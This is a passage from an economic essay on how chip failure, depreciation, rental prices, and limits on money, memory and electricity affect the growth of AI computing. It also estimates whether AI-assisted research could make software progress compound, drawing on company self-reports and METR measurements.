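Running a model takes far more equipment than storing it. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding one running copy of a 2-terabyte model takes at least 25 of them, which together can draw 17.5 kilowatts. A company with millions of customers needs many copies.

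Hardware failures disrupt a model less in use than in training, because copies in use can work separately. When a chip fails, the copy that depends on it stops, but other copies can take over its conversations if somebody saved the transcripts. The company still has to replace the chip. *ReviveMoE* cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month at IBM, with many faults needing repair by the manufacturer. If each failure disabled a different machine and nobody repaired any, 22 to 46% of the machines would be out of action after a year. After five years, only 5 to 30% would still work.

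A model's weights could outlast the machines that run it as long as somebody kept moving them to new disks. A digital mind could therefore survive a long chip shortage by not running. Restarting it would take new hardware, so the cost of replacement affects its growth much more than its survival.

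## How much the replacement of hardware slows growth

A digital mind can wait out a chip shortage in storage, but it can grow only if somebody adds hardware faster than the old hardware drops out. Economists use the same equation for any stock of equipment:

next year's H = H − δH + I

H is the amount of hardware (K already stands for knowledge), δ is the share of it lost to depreciation during the year, and I is new investment. An owner of 100,000 chips who loses 20% in a year must buy 20,000 to keep the fleet the same size. Buying 30,000 makes the fleet grow by 10%.

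### Broken, outdated or written off

People use "depreciation" to mean several things. A chip can fail beyond repair. It can also become obsolete, which means that it still works but a newer chip would do the job so much more cheaply that the owner prefers to switch. Accountants use the word for spreading the purchase price over an assumed number of years. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year if the company assumes a four-year life and $5,000 if it assumes eight. The longer life raises reported profit without any change to the chip.

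Only failure forces an owner to lose computing power. An owner has reason to scrap a working chip only if the replacement gives more computing for the same money or electricity, so obsolescence normally comes with a gain in capacity. A chip's accounting life has no direct effect on the number of chips, though it may affect how willing investors are to pay for more of them.

### How long AI chips last

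In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, accused the big technology companies of overstating how long their chips last. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every year or two, and Burry thinks this makes the old ones lose their economic value well before the accounts show it.

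The companies had been lengthening the periods over which they depreciated their servers. Amazon went from three years to four in 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). Microsoft went from four to six in 2022, and Alphabet moved to six in 2023, according to Infostart's *Mesterséges intelligencia* (2026). Meta adopted 5.5 years for most of its servers in January 2025, which cut its depreciation for the year by $2.92 billion, according to Feeley's *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (2026). Amazon has since shortened its period from six years back to five, which added $889 million to its costs in the first nine months of 2025, according to Dr. Web's *Die KI-Bilanzlüge*.

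There is little good evidence on how often chips physically fail. Infostart quotes an unnamed AI architect at Google who estimated that heavily used chips last only one to three years, but this is one person's guess. Goedecke, a blogger, doubts that estimate and points to evidence that chips last longer. Google says it has eight-year-old chips of its own design running at full utilisation, and in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. Goedecke also found an online claim that a university cluster had lost less than 20% of its chips in six years, which would be a loss of less than 4% a year.

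These are anecdotes, mostly from people with something to sell. They are also hard to compare with IBM's failure rates of 2 to 5% a month, because many of the faults at IBM were repairable. Still, it would be odd for Amazon to have kept every A100 server if most of the chips failed within three years.

Old chips are also worth more than Burry expected. The H100, which went on sale in 2022, rented for $3.28 an hour in September 2026, 22% more than a month earlier, according to the Korean journalist 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* ("Even Nvidia's old H100 is getting scarce"). By October its rent had risen about 35% since January, and even the older A100 cost more than at the start of the year. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* takes these figures from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. The firm found that rents for every chip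 it tracked were 9 to 143% higher than if they had fallen steadily to zero over six years.

Burry replied that high rents for old chips reflect shortages of memory and power, not the chips' durability. Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Warns Nvidia, AI Infrastructure Expansion Mirroring 1960s Computer Leasing Bubble* reports his argument that these rents will drop when the shortages ease and Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips arrive in volume. He compares today's owners to the firms that leased out IBM computers in 1968. Those firms assumed that the machines would last eight years, while IBM assumed four. The firms were right about how long the machines would last, but IBM brought out a better model, rents collapsed, and by 1970 the firms' shares had fallen by about 80%.

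The September rents give Burry some support, since customers do seem to be paying largely for memory. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and draws the same 700 watts, but has more and faster memory. It rented for $4.56, 39% more than the H100, and its rent had risen 160% since January, compared with 35% for the H100.

Limited power gives owners another reason to replace working chips. In a building that can't get more electricity, an old chip uses watts that a better one could use. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that new chips may earn several times as much per kilowatt, which would make an H100 uneconomical to run even if it worked perfectly. In September the gap was smaller. The newer B200, which draws about 1,000 watts, rented for $6.75 an hour, or about $6.75 per kilowatt-hour, compared with $4.69 for the H100 and $6.51 for the H200. The cost of electricity hardly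 matters at these rents. If cooling and the rest of the server double an H100's consumption and power costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an hour's electricity costs 14 cents, so the rent would have to fall by about 96% before the owner would save money by switching the chip off.

Burry may therefore be right about the accounts and about investors losing money, even if the chips keep working. The computers that ruined the leasing firms kept running after 1970. A collapse in the value of old chips would mostly mean that computing had become cheap. But it could slow the growth of machine intelligence if owners who had borrowed against those chips could no longer raise money to buy new ones.

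### The cost of standing still

When chips improve quickly, replacing them is cheap. Suppose the computing power a dollar buys grows by 40% a year, and an owner only wants to keep the fleet's total computing power constant. If chips last five years, a fifth of the fleet needs replacing each year. After five years a dollar buys 5.4 times as much computing (1.4⁵), so matching an old chip costs about 19% of its original price, and upkeep costs about 4% of the fleet's original cost each year. If chips last only two years, half the fleet needs replacing each year at 51% of the old price, and upkeep costs about 26%. Without any improvement, annual upkeep would cost 20% with five-year chips and 50% with two-year chips.

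This calculation values the whole fleet at the original price of the chips being retired. The owner paid less for the newer chips, so upkeep is a slightly larger share of actual spending, about 7% in the five-year case and 30% in the two-year case.

The assumed 40% is close to the recent rate. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. But it grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

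| Yearly improvement | Upkeep if chips last 5 years | Upkeep if chips last 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20% | 50% |
| 6% | 15% | 45% |
| 40% | 4% | 26% |
| 49% | 3% | 23% |

Upkeep is therefore cheap only while chips keep improving. Epoch AI's data end in 2025, before most of the rise in rents. A shortage that pushed up chip prices could bring back the conditions of the second row. The estimates also count only the chip and its theoretical peak speed. A new chip may need different cooling and power equipment, which doesn't improve by 49% a year.

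Most new AI hardware currently expands the stock rather than replacing lost capacity. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, multiplying by about 3.3 each year, according to Epoch AI figures in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. In the capital equation, a fleet growing at this rate and losing 20% of its computing power each year has to add 2.5 times its present size over the year, and only 8% of that addition replaces what it lost. Even if the fleet lost half its power each year, replacement would take only 18% of the addition.

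### What limits expansion

If a dollar buys 49% more computing each year, spending has to grow about 2.2 times a year for total computing to double every seven months, or grow 3.3 times a year. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% in a year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year.

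Spending can't grow 2.2 times a year for long. Starting from $740 billion in 2026, it would reach about $17 trillion in 2030, more than half of what the American economy now produces in a year. Forecasts for 2027 are already below that path. Bank of America expects about $1.16 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). That is roughly 57% more than in 2026, though the bank may be counting more companies than Fitzgerald does. If each dollar also buys 49% more computing, that spending would buy about 2.3 times as much computing as in 2026.

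Even these companies have begun to run short of money. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left over after investment in the third quarter of 2025. A year later they were short by $45.2 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* ("Tech giants lost $900 billion in value because of AI"). Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares and that Meta is considering $95 billion. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) adds that the advertising and retail businesses that used to pay for this investment are growing more slowly. So far, investors have pushed down the companies' share prices but have not forced them to cut their plans much.

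More money can't quickly remove some of the other limits. Microsoft lowered its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Nvidia's finance chief said in August that supply would remain a constraint at least until the end of the company's 2028 fiscal year, as Duprey (2026) reports in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*. AI chips also need stacked memory that only three companies make in quantity. High prices pay for new memory factories, but building one and getting it running takes years.

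Electricity may be the slowest to expand. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected growth of about 15% a year, to about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. If AI computing power grew 3.3-fold a year and computing per watt improved by 40% a year, AI's electricity use would grow about 2.3-fold a year, or roughly 70-fold in five years. AI uses only part of data centres' electricity, so its use can grow faster than the total for a while, but not for many years.

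The power also has to reach the building. The IEA found that a new data centre takes two or three years to build, while a new transmission line in a rich country takes four to eight. It estimated that about a fifth of planned data centres were at risk of delay. Companies can avoid the wait for a grid connection by putting gas turbines or batteries next to the building, or they can build where the grid has spare capacity. This costs more, and there are waiting lists for turbines too. Local opposition is harder to overcome with money. Residents' objections ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

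In late 2026, memory, power and finance all limit growth, and the most important limit varies by company. Spending can ease the limits on memory and power over several years, but only higher earnings or more patient investors can ease the limit on finance.

Chip lifetimes make little difference to growth in the long run. If companies spent the same amount on chips every year and computing power per dollar improved by 49% a year, each year's purchases would contain 49% more computing power than the last. The whole fleet would eventually grow at that rate too, doubling about every 21 months. If 50% of the fleet were lost each year instead of 20%, the fleet would be about 30% smaller at any given time but would grow just as fast.

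This holds as long as the money comes from outside. Hardware lifetimes matter much more if the machines have to pay for their own expansion. If the fleet earns enough each year to buy new computing power equal to 60% of what it has, it grows by 40% a year when it loses 20% of its computing power annually, and by only 10% when it loses half. A self-sufficient machine economy of the kind NASA's engineers imagined would be in this position.

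### How strong the feedback has been

More chips mean more copies and more experiments, so in the simple model of knowledge they raise *a*, the rate of discovery. Whether discovery then speeds itself up depends on φ. When φ is below 1, knowledge can keep growing at a steady rate only if *a* grows too, and measuring how fast research effort has had to rise gives an estimate of φ:

φ = 1 − (growth rate of research effort) / (growth rate of knowledge)

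The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) reports that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore grew by about 7% a year while transistor counts grew by about 35% (both as continuous rates), which makes φ about 0.8. For the American economy as a whole, the paper reports that research productivity halves every 13 years, a fall of about 5.3% a year. If knowledge is measured by the economy's productivity, which grows by about 1.7% a year, φ is about −2.

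The gap between 0.8 and −2 is partly due to units, because doubling transistor counts is very different from doubling economic productivity. But both values are below 1. Cunningham and colleagues report that estimates of φ from studies of software and AI algorithms are also below 1, as long as people do the research.

AI research has an additional loop, in which better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to improve the software. Cunningham and colleagues define software efficiency as the inverse of the computing needed to train a model to a given level. For the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it rose about 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5 times a year. Their condition for progress that accelerates without any more people or chips is

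φ + (effect of efficiency on capability) × (effect of capability on discovery) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%. AI could therefore make the total exceed 1 even if φ stayed below 1.

By some estimates, software efficiency and the effort going into AI research have both roughly tripled each year. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many tests. To keep up the pace without more people or chips, that 7-point gain would have to triple research effort by itself, which means about 15% more effort for each point.

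They estimate that the real figure is about a 9% gain in productivity per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when coding assistants gave little or no measurable benefit. In April 2026, Anthropic staff reported that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, compounded.

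With these numbers, AI's help closes a bit more than half of the gap between φ and 1. The total is about 0.56 if φ is 0 and about 0.91 if φ is 0.8, and neither is enough for compounding.

But the margin is thin, and small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that software efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times a year. With the higher figure, and all else equal, the threshold would be about 7% a point, and 9% would exceed it. But a fourfold gain for engineers produces a smaller gain in research, because research also needs chips. If salaries make up a third of the cost, the 9% shrinks to about 3%. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and the last few points were probably worth more than the first few. In METR (2026), a note for an organisation that tests AI capabilities, two of the paper's economists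 call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What the companies report about themselves

The fourfold figure comes from Anthropic's employees, and the company's other measurements are also self-reported. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff used to write all their code themselves, then pasted in snippets from chatbots, and later had agents write and edit whole files. According to Anthropic's figures, as summarised in *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude now writes about 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before a preview of the company's coding tool came out, and output per person has risen about eightfold.

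That eightfold rise is in lines of code, which are easy to count but a poor measure of discovery, since an agent may write 200 lines where a careful programmer would write 40. Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its human researchers. Mythos Preview's were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from about half the time for the Claude models of 2025. This is a better measure of discovery, but outsiders can't check how Anthropic chose the decisions, and the company profits when people believe its models are good at research. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported smaller gains, saying that AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive, but these figures are their own estimates.

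Willison (2026) reproduces a chart published by OpenAI in which daily AI spending for the company's median researcher rises from nearly nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. At a wage of $150 an hour, that would pay for four hours of a person's time. The spending shows that OpenAI considers the help worth paying for, but it doesn't measure how much the help speeds up progress.

METR has tried to measure results instead, using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement now takes about 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. That would pay people for about four 1% improvements, but the models made only small contributions.

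*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) suggests why results like this can coexist with impressive stories about AI discoveries. It compares an AI agent to a robot that picks only the apples it can reach. The robot clears the low branches quickly, which looks like a great acceleration, but people still have to climb for the rest. The next model will pick more only if it can reach higher.

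### Whether scarce chips halt software progress

An AI researcher usually has to train a model to test an idea. OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research computing for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If a company gained a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

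How bad this would be depends on whether thought can substitute for experiments. If every idea needs a fixed amount of computing to test, ten times as many researchers with the same chips produce no more than before. If thought and experiments matter equally and can partly replace each other, so that output is proportional to the square root of each, ten times as many researchers produce about 3.2 times as much. Better researchers could also drop bad ideas without testing them, test others on small models, and make experiments run faster.

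These cases are hard to tell apart using past data, because companies have added people and chips at about the same rate. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to separate them in 2025 by using changes in the relative cost of researchers and computing, but Cunningham and colleagues call the result inconclusive. It is unclear whether useful experiments have to get bigger as the best models do. If techniques that work on small models also work on large ones, a fixed supply of chips can support more and more experiments as software improves. But if researchers must test near large scale to find out what works there, they will still need more chips even with better software.

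Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for the second possibility. They found that algorithms for the early, largest stage of training improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the biggest models but only 1.5 for small ones. Many of the best ideas therefore help only when there is a lot of computing power. In the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of software quality and computing power. With computing power fixed at 10, capability can't exceed 100 however good the software becomes.

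Gundlach's finding has another possible explanation. Companies were buying more chips every year, so researchers had good reason to look for methods that suited large models. A chip shortage might turn their attention to different methods. This seems plausible, but nobody has tested it at the scale that matters.

A speed-up could also fade once AI has improved everything it is good at improving. Amdahl's law applies here as it does to extra copies, so if half of the computing used in training goes to a process that AI can't improve, the total gain stays below twofold. Some improvements also have natural limits. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast.

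### What feedback below 1 can still do

Feedback that is too weak to compound can still make progress much faster. If spending levelled off, research effort would grow only as fast as computing got cheaper, at 49% a year. On the estimate that software efficiency grows at the same rate as research effort, it would also eventually grow by about 49% a year without help from AI. If AI closed 56% of the gap between φ and 1, software efficiency in the model would instead multiply by about 2.5 each year. This growth would still depend on adding hardware every year, and would die away if the additions stopped.

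Growth in hardware can also become part of the feedback. More capable AI earns more, its owners buy more chips with the money, and those chips make the next model more capable. Cunningham and colleagues show that with this hardware loop included, progress can accelerate even if the software loop is too weak by itself. They don't estimate how strong the hardware loop is. In 2026 AI companies still paid for much of their expansion with investors' money instead of revenue, so the loop depended partly on investors' expectations.

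φ might rise above 1 in some kinds of work but not in others. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely to come first in tasks with quick and reliable tests, such as programming and mathematics. AI might then rapidly improve at making AI programs efficient while making much slower progress in medicine.
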